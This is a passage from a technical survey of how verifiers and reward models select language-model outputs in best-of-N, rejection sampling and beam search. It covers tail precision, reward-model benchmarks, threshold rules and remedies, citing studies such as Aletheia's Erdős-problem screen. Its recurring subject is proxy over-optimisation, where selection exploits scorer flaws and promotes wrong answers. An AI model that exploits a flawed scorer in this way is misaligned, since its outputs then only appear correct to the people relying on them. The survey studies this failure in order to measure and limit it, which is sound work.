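Pass@N fell more than best-of-N when the annotators' judgments replaced answer matching, and much of its apparent lead disappeared. Under answer matching, pass@N gives credit if any of the N solutions has the right answer, even by a lucky guess. Pass@N is the ceiling for any method of selecting among the N solutions, so a developer who measures it by matching answers will overestimate how much a better verifier could achieve.

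Neither the open models nor GPT-4o detected flawed reasoning well when checking 453 solutions that the annotators had graded.

A skipped step makes a written solution incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed. Wang and colleagues also didn't test models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. Such models are now standard, so current rates could be quite different. Someone who only needs the number 245 may not care how the model got it, but the flaws matter more if people will rely on the argument or developers will train another model on it.

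### An AI screen of 700 open problems

Research problems have no answer key, so a system has to judge its own solutions before experts see them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed them over his career. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks solutions written in ordinary mathematical language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened when mathematicians graded the solutions that passed:

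| Outcome | Number | Share of graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Solutions that passed the AI check | 212 | – |
| Solutions with a definite grade | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Technically correct and solving the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The mathematicians could not definitively grade the remaining 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The verifier's precision was therefore about 32% if a valid argument is enough, and 6.5% if the argument must also address the right problem.

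The 50 solutions that make up the difference were valid answers to misread problems, and the misreading often made the problem trivial. Some problem statements had lost a condition in transcription, and others used terms with more than one accepted meaning. A proof checker would not have caught these errors because the arguments were valid.

Of the 13 that solved the intended problem, nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those solutions in print and had apparently rediscovered the other four. The remaining four of the 13 seemed to be new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as experts found earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, argues for judging validity, faithfulness to the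 intended problem and originality separately. In the Erdős study, precision depends almost entirely on which of these criteria one uses.

The team did not have time to grade the 488 solutions that failed the AI check, so nobody knows how many correct ones it rejected, and 13 out of 700 is not a reliable success rate for proofs. If the check rejected no correct solutions, about 9% of all the solutions were technically correct, and the share among those that passed was 3.4 times as high. If it rejected some, the base rate was higher and the improvement smaller.

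Expert labels were not perfectly reliable either. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the original solution to one problem accepted it. The fifth did not, because one step cited "standard comparison theorems" without details. They still disagreed after discussing it.

The study describes one system as it was a year ago, and AI mathematics has advanced quickly since. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), most expert assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions to First Proof, a later set of ten research questions. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean-checked proofs. Checking a proof in Lean rules out nearly all flawed arguments, but it can't show whether the question was misread.

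### Reward models on five tasks

These checks all either pass or reject an output, whereas reward models rank outputs. Gui and colleagues studied reward models using public data from a benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has 32 answers to each prompt, each known to be correct or incorrect. Four language models from 2024 wrote the answers. The five tasks, with about 500 prompts each, were competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following precise instructions (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+).

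Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. Tail excess, measured here on the top four of the 32 answers, was negative in only six of them, all on MBPP+:

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
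| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Where the best N was 1, using the reward model to choose among two or more samples lowered accuracy. With Starling-7B, best-of-32 was 16.5 points less accurate than returning a random program. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically supported rise and then fall in accuracy, and the 95% interval for the drop was 1.8 to 10.0 points.

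Even these six failures depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between writers. A reward model's result on one language model's code therefore may not hold for another's, and pooling the results can obscure a failure as large as −12.7 points.

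The other 59 combinations are encouraging because they show that current reward models' top-ranked answers in pools of 32 were usually better than average. But pools of that size provide almost no evidence about searches over thousands of answers.

### Was average accuracy as good a warning?

The rank accuracies in the table suggest that it was. Four of the six reward models ranked correct and incorrect programs less accurately than chance, and the other two did only slightly better. An evaluator with labelled answers for this task would have rejected all six without looking separately at the top scores.

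Gui and colleagues made the comparison more formally by splitting the prompts for each combination in half. They used one half to measure the risk and choose a limit on N, and the other to check whether that limit raised accuracy. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 trials in total. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

They then tested how well each measure picked out those nine trials. Here the AUC is the probability that a trial where the limit helped had a worse reading than a trial where it didn't. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972. Out of 9 × 121, or 1,089, pairs, that is about 19 errors for tail excess and about 30 for rank accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.003 to 0.042, which includes zero. Tail excess also had higher average precision, which is more sensitive to rare events, at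 0.825 against 0.747, but the interval for that difference included zero too.

The width of the band affects the AUC about as much as the choice of measure does. With the top two answers instead of the top four, the AUC of tail excess drops to 0.972, the same as for rank accuracy. With the top eight it is 0.976. Since nearly all the useful limits were on a single task, the data can't show which measure would be better on other tasks.

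The earlier test in which the Tulu reward model scored maths answers without their questions is cleaner, because only the reward model's input changed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 6.0 points between N = 4 and N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). None of the other 15 combinations of task, reward model and input in the original experiment had a statistically supported decline.

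Rank accuracy was a warning sign here too, falling from 74% to 58%, but an imprecise one. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, the same reward model had a rank accuracy of only 57% without the questions, yet accuracy there showed no clear decline.

The cause of the MATH-500 failure is still unclear. When the team restored the usual conversation format but still left out the question, the drop shrank to 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The team didn't test changing the format while keeping the question, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

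### Two readings of the result

Average ranking quality may be good enough in practice. It needs no special sampling of high scores, it uses every label, and in these pools it identified the dangerous combinations about as well as tail excess did. Gui and colleagues accept this, and say their data rule out any claim that it cannot predict the problem.

There is reason to expect the two measures to agree in pools of this size, because the top few answers are a large enough share of the pool to change rank accuracy noticeably. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct and the proxy orders all but the top fraction δ at random. Rank accuracy is then ½ + δ if every answer in that top fraction is correct, and ½ − δ if every one is wrong. For the top four of 32 answers, that is 62.5% or 37.5%. For the top 0.1%, it is 50.1% or 49.9%, even though the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers falls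 in that band 63% of the time.

The failures that Gui and colleagues found affected a wide range of scores. In the MATH-500 case, accuracy peaked so early that Q(u), the share of correct answers at each score quantile, must have started to fall near the 75th percentile. A fault that affects a quarter of the scores will lower almost any average, so the near-tie between the two measures is mostly evidence about wide faults like these, not narrow ones.

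The other reading starts from what rank accuracy cannot show even when it is measured perfectly. It is a single number, and it doesn't indicate at which N accuracy will start to fall. The rank calibration curve does, because best-of-N draws mainly on the top 1/N of scores. Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-1.8B and InternLM2-7B had rank accuracies within 2.5 points of one another on MBPP+, but they lost 7.6, 4.5 and 17.1 points by N = 32. Their tail excesses put them in the right order. (Both figures come from the same answers, so this describes the failures and doesn't test a forecast.)

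Rank accuracy can also stay high despite a rare fault. A proxy might give its top score to one wrong answer out of 32 and order the other 31 perfectly. If 16 of the 32 answers are correct, the proxy would correctly order 240 of the 256 pairs containing one correct and one wrong answer, a rank accuracy of 94%, but best-of-32 would always select the wrong answer. With 256 answers, half of them correct, the same fault would leave rank accuracy above 99%. In the simulation with noisier scores for worse outputs, a proxy that ordered 83% of pairs correctly also failed at large N.

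The two readings are compatible. Low rank accuracy on the task at hand is easy to measure and a good reason to reject a proxy, but high rank accuracy is weaker evidence for trusting one, because it can miss the narrow faults that matter at large N. Nobody has yet shown that such faults are common in real reward models, and a pool of 32 or even 256 answers per prompt is poorly suited to finding them.

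### What benchmark scores say about best-of-N

Developers often choose a reward model from a public leaderboard without labelling any answers themselves. Early benchmarks measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores also produced larger best-of-N gains on HumanEval and MATH, in tests where one 13-billion-parameter model wrote the answers.

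Newer benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use one correct answer and three incorrect ones for most prompts, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. Scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N performance. Average scores can still hide large differences between tasks. The leading reward model scored 84% overall, but 98% on spotting off-topic answers and 66% on checking precise instructions.

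*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models both on pairs of responses and on lists from which they had to pick the winner. Scores were 17.5 points lower on average on the lists. Some of this drop is expected, because a judge that is right on 80% of independent pairs would rank the winner above two rivals 64% of the time and above three rivals 51% of the time. But the size of the drop varied between models. On questions about harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B had nearly equal pairwise accuracies (66% and 67%), but their list accuracies were 30% and 49%.

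The list scores also generally agreed better with results on outside benchmarks when reward models chose among five answers. The original RewardBench, which uses pairs, agreed poorly with those results. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for RMB, and its labels matched those of human annotators on only 75% to 78% of sampled pairs, so small differences between reward models on RMB may not be meaningful.

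Reward models with good general scores still failed on MBPP+. Eurus-7B was the best of RMB's dedicated reward models at judging helpfulness, with a pairwise accuracy of 82%, but on MBPP+ its rank accuracy was 54% and its tail excess was negative. InternLM2-7B had a pairwise accuracy of 78% on RMB and a rank accuracy of 45% on MBPP+. Average accuracy was a useful warning in Gui and colleagues' data because they measured it on the same task and answers.

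Testing only one wording of each prompt can also mislead. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model picks the best of four responses and whether its ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. A reward model can pick the right response and still fail the paraphrase test.

Benchmark rankings predict best-of-N results much less well when the best answer depends on the user's personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its own ranking of reward models and their ranking by best-of-N results. The correlation was only 0.09 for two other personalised benchmarks.

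Best-of-four tests are closer to actual use than pairwise tests, but they still mostly test ordinary scores, because only 4% of winners at N = 4 come from the top 1%. Verifiers A and B from the earlier example differed by less than one point at N = 4 and by 26 points at N = 64, so a best-of-four benchmark would have scored them about the same.

Even a high correlation with real results does not usefully limit how bad a particular choice could be. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the most a developer could lose by picking the highest-scoring candidate, given only the published correlation r. With K candidates, the correlation rules out the largest possible loss only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 covers 113 reward models, and with that many candidates r would have to be above about 0.987 to rule out that loss.

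Viola also ran four larger audits, including one on PPE's sets of 32 answers, and found that 766 of 798 correlations guaranteed nothing. These results describe the worst case among all evaluators that could have produced each correlation, so a typical evaluator may lose much less.

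## How should thresholds be set for a single answer and for the best of 64?

The right threshold for a single answer depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with what a correct one is worth. Let b be the benefit of returning a correct answer and c the cost of returning a wrong one, and count returning nothing as zero. An answer with probability p of being correct is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

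p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the cutoff is 50%. If it does four times as much harm (c = 4b), the cutoff is 80%.

Returning no answer can have a nonzero value v, which changes the cutoff to (c + v) / (b + c). If the system can pass the question to a person, v is the value of doing so minus the person's pay. With c = 4b and v = b/2, the cutoff rises from 80% to 90%. If users dislike getting no answer, v is negative and the cutoff falls.

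Equivalently, the odds that an answer is correct must exceed c/b. Those odds are the base-rate odds times the slope of the ROC curve at the answer's score. If c = 4b, the slope must be above 16 when the base rate is 20%, and above 396 when it is 1%.

### Why the rule uses correctness at the score itself

The p in the rule is P(correct | this score), whereas tail precision averages over every score above the threshold. In this invented example, an AI judge gives marks out of ten, and c = 4b:

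| Mark | Answers | Correct | Net benefit of returning them | Tail precision from this mark up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 95 | +75b | 95% |
| 9 | 100 | 85 | +25b | 90% |
| 8 | 100 | 66 | −70b | 82% |

A developer who wanted tail precision above 80% would accept answers marked 8, 9 or 10 and gain 30b. Accepting only those marked 9 or 10 would gain 100b. Including the answers marked 8 reduces the gain by 70b, but tail precision stays above 80% because the answers marked 9 and 10 are more often correct.

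The best rule may not be a threshold on the score. In the earlier pool of 10,000 outputs, about 70% of those in verifier B's middle band of scores are correct, but only 40% of its top 100 are. If c = b, the cutoff is a 50% chance of being correct, so a system should return outputs from the middle band and withhold the top 100.

A typical reward model's score isn't a probability, so applying the rule requires labeling outputs that score near the threshold. If about 80% of 100 labeled outputs are correct, the margin of error is still eight percentage points either way. *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Rho, 2025) proposes giving the score a fixed meaning by letting people who compare two responses reject both. The reward model then learns the log-odds that a person would choose a response over rejecting everything. A score of zero means a 50%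 chance of being acceptable, and the rule becomes a score above ln(c/b), or about 1.4 for c = 4b. This works only if the learned scores are well calibrated, and checking that still requires some labels.

### Three policies for 64 samples

In this comparison, rejection sampling returns nothing if all 64 attempts are rejected, while best-of-64 always returns an output. A third policy, best-of-64 with a floor, returns the highest-scoring output only if it reaches a minimum score.

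The table applies all three to verifiers A and B on a prompt with a base rate of 20%. At the lenient threshold, the outputs the two verifiers accept are equally accurate, but 98% of the outputs in A's top 1% are correct, compared with 40% in B's. Net benefit is per run, with c = 4b.

| Policy | Runs that return an answer | A: correct | A: net benefit | B: correct | B: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
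| First output in the top 26% | nearly 100% | 69% | −0.54b | 69% | −0.54b |
| Highest score of 64 | 100% | 82% | +0.11b | 56% | −1.20b |
| Highest score of 64, if in the top 1% | 47% | 98% | +0.43b | 40% | −0.95b |

With A, the score floor quadruples the net benefit, even though the system gives no answer more than half the time. No policy makes B worth using with this penalty for wrong answers, because none of its score bands is more than 80% correct.

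### Why more attempts can lower precision

On a single prompt, extra attempts do not change the precision of rejection sampling. Let q = πT + (1 − π)F be the chance that one output passes. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − q)^(k−1)·πT. Summing over up to N attempts gives

P(correct answer returned) = πT/q × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The bracketed term is the probability that the system returns an answer. Dividing by it leaves πT/q, the verifier's precision, which doesn't depend on N.

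For a given prompt and score, the highest-scoring of 64 outputs is as likely to be correct as a single output with that score.

In a real system, prompts don't come labeled as solvable or unsolvable. If the model cannot solve a prompt, any answer that passes is a false positive. With a false positive rate of 1%, a single attempt passes 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

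Suppose half of a system's prompts have a base rate of 20% and the model can't solve the other half. The verifier passes 60% of correct outputs and 1% of incorrect ones, and the system returns the first output that passes:

| Maximum attempts | Prompts answered | Answers correct | Net benefit per prompt (c = 4b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 87% | +0.02b |
| 7 | 34% | 84% | +0.08b |
| 16 | 52% | 80% | +0.01b |
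| 64 | 74% | 64% | −0.61b |

Nearly all the solvable prompts get an answer within the first 20 or 30 attempts. After that, most new passes come from prompts that have no correct outputs. The best limit here is seven attempts, even if we ignore the compute used for sampling.

A threshold that suits single answers can be too lenient for 64 attempts. In this example, an answer that passes on a single attempt is 87% likely to be correct, which is above the 80% cutoff, but the first answer to pass in up to 64 attempts is only 64% likely to be correct. To set a threshold for best-of-64, a developer should label the winners of best-of-64 runs on many prompts, not a sample of single answers.

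### A stricter threshold for many samples

If a model writes N outputs, the expected number of false passes is N(1 − π)F. Keeping it at or below a chosen level ε requires

F ≤ ε / (N(1 − π))

For N = 64, a base rate π of 20% and ε = 0.05, F must be below about 0.1%. On a prompt the model cannot solve, π is zero and the limit is 0.078%. The chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed the expected number of false passes, so it is at most 5%. Statisticians use the same step, the Bonferroni correction, when they run many tests at once.

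In the mixed example, suppose the correction gives a stricter threshold that lowers F from 1% to 0.075% and T from 60% to 30%. With up to 64 attempts, the system then answers 51% of prompts, and 94% of its answers are correct. The net benefit rises from −0.61b to +0.37b per prompt.

A low T is acceptable on easier prompts when the system draws many samples. With a base rate of 20% and a T of 20%, at least one correct output passes in 93% of runs of 64. With the same T and a base rate of 1%, that happens in only 12% of runs, so the system will leave most hard prompts unanswered.

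To support an F below 0.078% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,800 independent wrong outputs with no false passes among them. Wrong outputs are easy to collect from prompts with known answers that the model never reaches, because an automatic comparison with the answer can label them.

Raising the threshold improves precision only if the outputs it removes are correct less often than those that remain, which holds as long as Q(u) keeps rising. With B, removing the middle band lowers precision from 69% to 40%. A threshold with an F of 0.1% would accept about 13 of B's 10,000 outputs, and only 40% of those would be correct. At that threshold, B would accept at least one of 64 attempts only 8% of the time, and the accepted output would usually be wrong.

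### How many attempts are best?

Stroebl and colleagues used their HumanEval programs to find the best number of attempts. For each task, they simulated returning the first program to pass the original tests within K attempts, for K up to 200. A program that also passed the extended tests earned 1 point, one that failed them lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and returning nothing earned 0. They repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in random order.

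When false passes carry no penalty, more attempts never make the result worse. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the simulation treated computing as free. At a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using with those tests.

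The explanation is the same as in the mixed example. Most tasks were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and most of the later passes came from the hard ones.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, which could use many more attempts when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no evidence on which cost ratio applies to a real product, but they note that it could be far above 1 if a bug might create a security hole.

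These limits apply to a pass/fail verifier, which has no stricter setting. A developer using a numerical score can raise the threshold as the number of attempts grows. The equivalent for a verifier that runs tests is to write better tests.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Rejection sampling uses computing power more efficiently than best-of-N because it stops as soon as it finds a good output. Best-of-N draws all N outputs even if the first is good. If 20% of outputs are correct and the verifier is perfect, rejection sampling needs five draws on average and always returns a correct output, while best-of-5 returns one 67% of the time.

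Dorner and colleagues prove a general version for a single prompt. If the ROC curve is concave and the threshold is set so that rejection sampling uses N draws on average, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N. Any advantage disappears as N grows, because both methods approach the same accuracy.

For verifier A, whose curve is concave, rejection sampling that accepts only the top 1/64 of scores needs 64 draws on average. It is 87% accurate, compared with 82% for best-of-64. However, about 37% of runs need more than 64 draws, and 5% need more than 192.

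Dorner and colleagues tested the result with several Llama and Qwen3 models. On one GSM8K question, with Llama-3.2-3B generating the answers, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at equal compute with both verifiers tested. One verifier's ROC curve wasn't fully concave, so a small departure from the concavity assumption may not matter much.

They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. For practicality, they stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted a run with no accepted answer as wrong. Rejection sampling did better when both methods used few samples, and best-of-N caught up as it used more. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes one prompt and no limit on draws.

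Once a system has generated 64 outputs, the proof is no reason to prefer rejection sampling. If the curve is concave, the highest-scoring output is at least as likely to be correct as the first one to pass. Rejection sampling suits systems that generate answers one at a time and can tolerate delays, while best-of-64 with a floor suits those that generate them in parallel.

### Ways to limit the damage from bad high scores

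Several remedies reduce the harm when a proxy's highest scores are unreliable.

A budget cap limits N, the number of answers sampled. In their split-half trials, Gui and colleagues used one half of the data to choose a cap and applied it only if the top-scoring answers in that half were correct less often than average. Otherwise they left N at 32.

Softened selection picks among the N outputs at random but favours high scores. In the version that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study, the chance of picking output i is

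e^(βr_i) / Σ_j e^(βr_j)

where r is the proxy score, rescaled to a quantile between 0 and 1. At β = 0 every output is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N. If 64 outputs have evenly spaced scores, the highest-scoring one wins about 12% of the time at β = 8 and 63% at β = 64. Hsu and colleagues use a related rule that adjusts the weights for each prompt.

A third remedy lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs, which the reward model may overrate because it has seen few like them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score.

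Yano and colleagues' method can stop sampling early without any labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores as they arrive and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples has reached the estimated n*, the point where the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one. It always draws at least 32 samples.

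Rho's acceptability floor rises with N. He collects scores on prompts where the reward model rates very few outputs as acceptable. If G(s) is the share of these outputs scoring s or less, the floor t satisfies

G(t)^N = G(0)

Raising the floor as N grows keeps the chance that at least one of N outputs passes equal to the chance that a single output scores above zero. If 4% of outputs on hard prompts score above zero, the floor for N = 64 is the score that only 0.064% of outputs on those prompts exceed. In Rho's experiment, the floor rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32.

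| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap (Gui and colleagues) | 65 pairings of reward model and task, compared with best-of-32 | +0.85 points on average; +9.2 on the six with negative tail excess |
| Softened selection, using ranks (Gui and colleagues) | Same | +0.68 points on average; +9.2 on the same six |
| Softened selection (Aminian and colleagues) | Harmlessness of answers to risky prompts, weak reward model | Smaller decline at large N |
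| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs (Yu and colleagues) | GSM8K, best-of-512 | Accuracy of 81.1%, up from 71.5% |
| Early stopping (Yano and colleagues) | Maths, formal proof and programming problems | Higher accuracy with fewer samples where extra samples did harm; no gain in accuracy elsewhere |
| Rising floor (Rho) | Film reviews, up to 32 samples | Precision of 94.3%, up from 88.0%; 1,053 correct acceptances, down from 1,539 |

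Only the budget cap and rank-based softening were compared directly on the same data, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. Nearly all of the cap's average gain came from the six pairings with negative tail excess, since 9.2 points on six out of 65 is 0.85 points overall. Most of those six did best with only one or two samples, so the cap mostly meant not using the reward model. Softening gained as much on the six but lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59. A developer with enough labels to detect pairings with negative tail excess can therefore apply either method only to those.

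The penalty's gain looks larger, but the reward model it corrected was weak. Choosing answers by the penalty alone gave 80.3% on GSM8K at N = 512. On two other benchmarks, the penalty alone beat the penalty and reward model combined. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, final accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the penalty alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferring typical answers. That preference could lower accuracy on hard problems if the correct answers are unusual.

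In a separate comparison on GSM8K, raising the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy at N = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. Choosing the strength well requires labelled answers, although training the small network doesn't.

Early stopping is attractive because it needs no labels, but its main assumption fails on prompts the model cannot solve, where both bell curves describe wrong answers. It can also stop too late. In the earlier example of two bell curves, accuracy peaked at 18 samples, while n* was about 90. The minimum of 32 samples is far too many for most of the six bad pairings in Gui and colleagues' data.

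In Rho's small experiment, a 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined whether the results were positive enough. The system generated 16 outputs, checked the best against a floor and generated 16 more if it failed. This led to 63 false acceptances, compared with 210 for a version that drew all 32 outputs and used a fixed floor of zero. It also led to 486 fewer correct acceptances, so the stricter floor is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For less harmful mistakes, Rho also tested stopping after 16 outputs if the best scored above zero, which cut the average running time from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds.

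### Choosing N and t

A developer with a labelled set of prompts could choose both settings as follows:

1. Estimate b, c and the cost of generating one output. Calculate the cutoff c/(b + c), adjusting it if returning nothing has a value or cost of its own.
2. Collect prompts like those the system will face, including some that the model can't solve. Generate at least 64 outputs for each and label the highest-scoring ones.
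3. For N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, simulate the selection policy on these outputs. At each score level, estimate the share of selected outputs that are correct.
4. For each N, set t at the lowest score above which that share stays over the cutoff. If the share falls below the cutoff again among the highest scores, try a smaller N or send those outputs to a person.
5. Calculate the net benefit per prompt for each pair of N and t, subtracting the cost of sampling. Choose the pair with the highest result, or don't deploy the system if none is positive.
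6. Test the chosen pair on new prompts, and report the results separately for prompts the model rarely or never solves. Repeat the process after any change to the model, the proxy or the mix of prompts.

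## How should thresholds be set in beam search?

Beam search permanently discards unfinished answers after every step, so each step is another chance to lose every path that could still end correctly.

Plain beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step, so its score cutoff varies. If it keeps the best four of 16, the cutoff is the fourth-highest score. Setting a threshold therefore means choosing how many candidates to keep, perhaps with a minimum score as well.

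### What counts as a correct partial answer?

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a partial answer viable if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. This suits their proofs but is too generous for measurement, since a model could rescue almost any bad start by noticing the mistake and beginning again. A more useful definition of tail precision at step d is

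P(final answer correct | the search keeps the path at step d and a stated method completes it)

Which partial answer is better can depend on how the system completes it. Suppose that every next step from partial answer A leaves a 20% chance of a correct ending. From B, one next step in ten guarantees a correct ending and the rest guarantee a wrong one. If the model finishes each answer once, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 10%. If the system draws 16 next steps, picks the best with a perfect scorer and then finishes the answer, A still succeeds 20% of the time, but B succeeds 81% of the time.

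*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where beam search fails even though each path's score is exactly the average reward of its completions. One choice of first step always leads to a tiny reward, while another occasionally leads to the maximum reward. The first choice has twice the average reward, so the search drops every path to the maximum unless the number of beams grows exponentially with the answer's length.

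*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) instead values a partial answer by the expected highest reward among N completions. Suppose the scores of one path's completions follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's follow one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The first path is better for a single completion, but the best of ten averages about 4.5 for the first and 5.1 for the second. The reward is still a proxy score, so a wide spread may reflect scoring errors rather than a chance of better answers.

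### Twenty rounds of selection

Suppose a search starts with 16 candidates, keeps four beams at each step and writes four continuations of each. Over 20 steps, it scores 320 candidates. If each cut has a 98% chance of keeping at least one path that can still end correctly, the chance that such a path survives all 20 cuts is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Survival per step | After 5 steps | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
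|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the risk is concentrated on certain prompts, more than 67% of searches can keep a correct path to the end. For example, suppose 90% of prompts never lose their correct paths, while the other 10% have an 80% chance of keeping one at each step. The average at the first step is again 98%, and about 90% of searches keep a correct path to the end, but nearly all the searches on the difficult prompts fail.

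Extra beams are less useful when several candidates share errors. If each of four beams had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the scorer overrates one mistaken approach, all four beams may follow it, and the chance of losing every correct path could be close to 30%.

If a flaw in the scorer lets a wrong path survive one cut, the same flaw can let it survive every later cut. Twenty independent checks that each passed half of all wrong paths would together pass about one in a million, but twenty checks by a scorer that makes the same error at every step offer little more protection than one.

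Repeated selection can also find flaws that best-of-N would almost never reach. Best-of-64 makes any particular answer at most 64 times as likely as under the original model. Choosing the best of four next steps can make a step up to four times as likely, and over 20 steps these factors can multiply to 4^20, or about a trillion.

### Measuring errors at each depth

A false pass keeps a path that will lead to an incorrect output, which wastes computation and takes up a place in the beam. Wrongful pruning discards a path that would have led to a correct output, and it does the most harm when no other such path survives.

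To measure tail precision and the wrongful pruning rate, an evaluator can run the search on prompts with known answers and save every candidate, including the discarded ones. The evaluator then samples paths at several depths, completes each one a few times, and checks the final answers. The results for the kept paths give tail precision at that depth. The wrongful pruning rate is the share of searches that had at least one viable candidate before the cut but none after it.

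*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) used this approach with four completions per candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. It counted a path as valid if any completion reached the right answer. A path with a 10% chance of success would fail all four completions 66% of the time and all 16 about 19% of the time, so the paper probably labeled some valid paths as invalid.

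The reliability of scores needs to be measured separately at each depth because it is often lower early on. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual reasoning steps. The correlation between its scores and whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets outside the PRM's training data.

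Pooling prompts can make precision late in the search look too high, because a system with a minimum score may have dropped many difficult prompts by then.

### Does guided search beat sampling whole answers?

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that beams can be too wide. The study used beam search to summarise Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and scored candidates by the model's own word probabilities. Five beams raised the win rate against reference summaries by 10–15% compared with one beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers.

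Yu and colleagues compared guided search with sampling whole solutions independently. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve GSM8K and MATH problems. They guided the search with either a PRM or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer. They measured coverage, which is pass@N on the finished solutions.

With one finished solution, PRM-guided search on GSM8K had a lead of more than 20 percentage points. It had lost the lead by 16 solutions and was about five points behind at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the value model's results with DeepSeekMath:

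| MATH problems | Search's lead with 1 solution (points) | With 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

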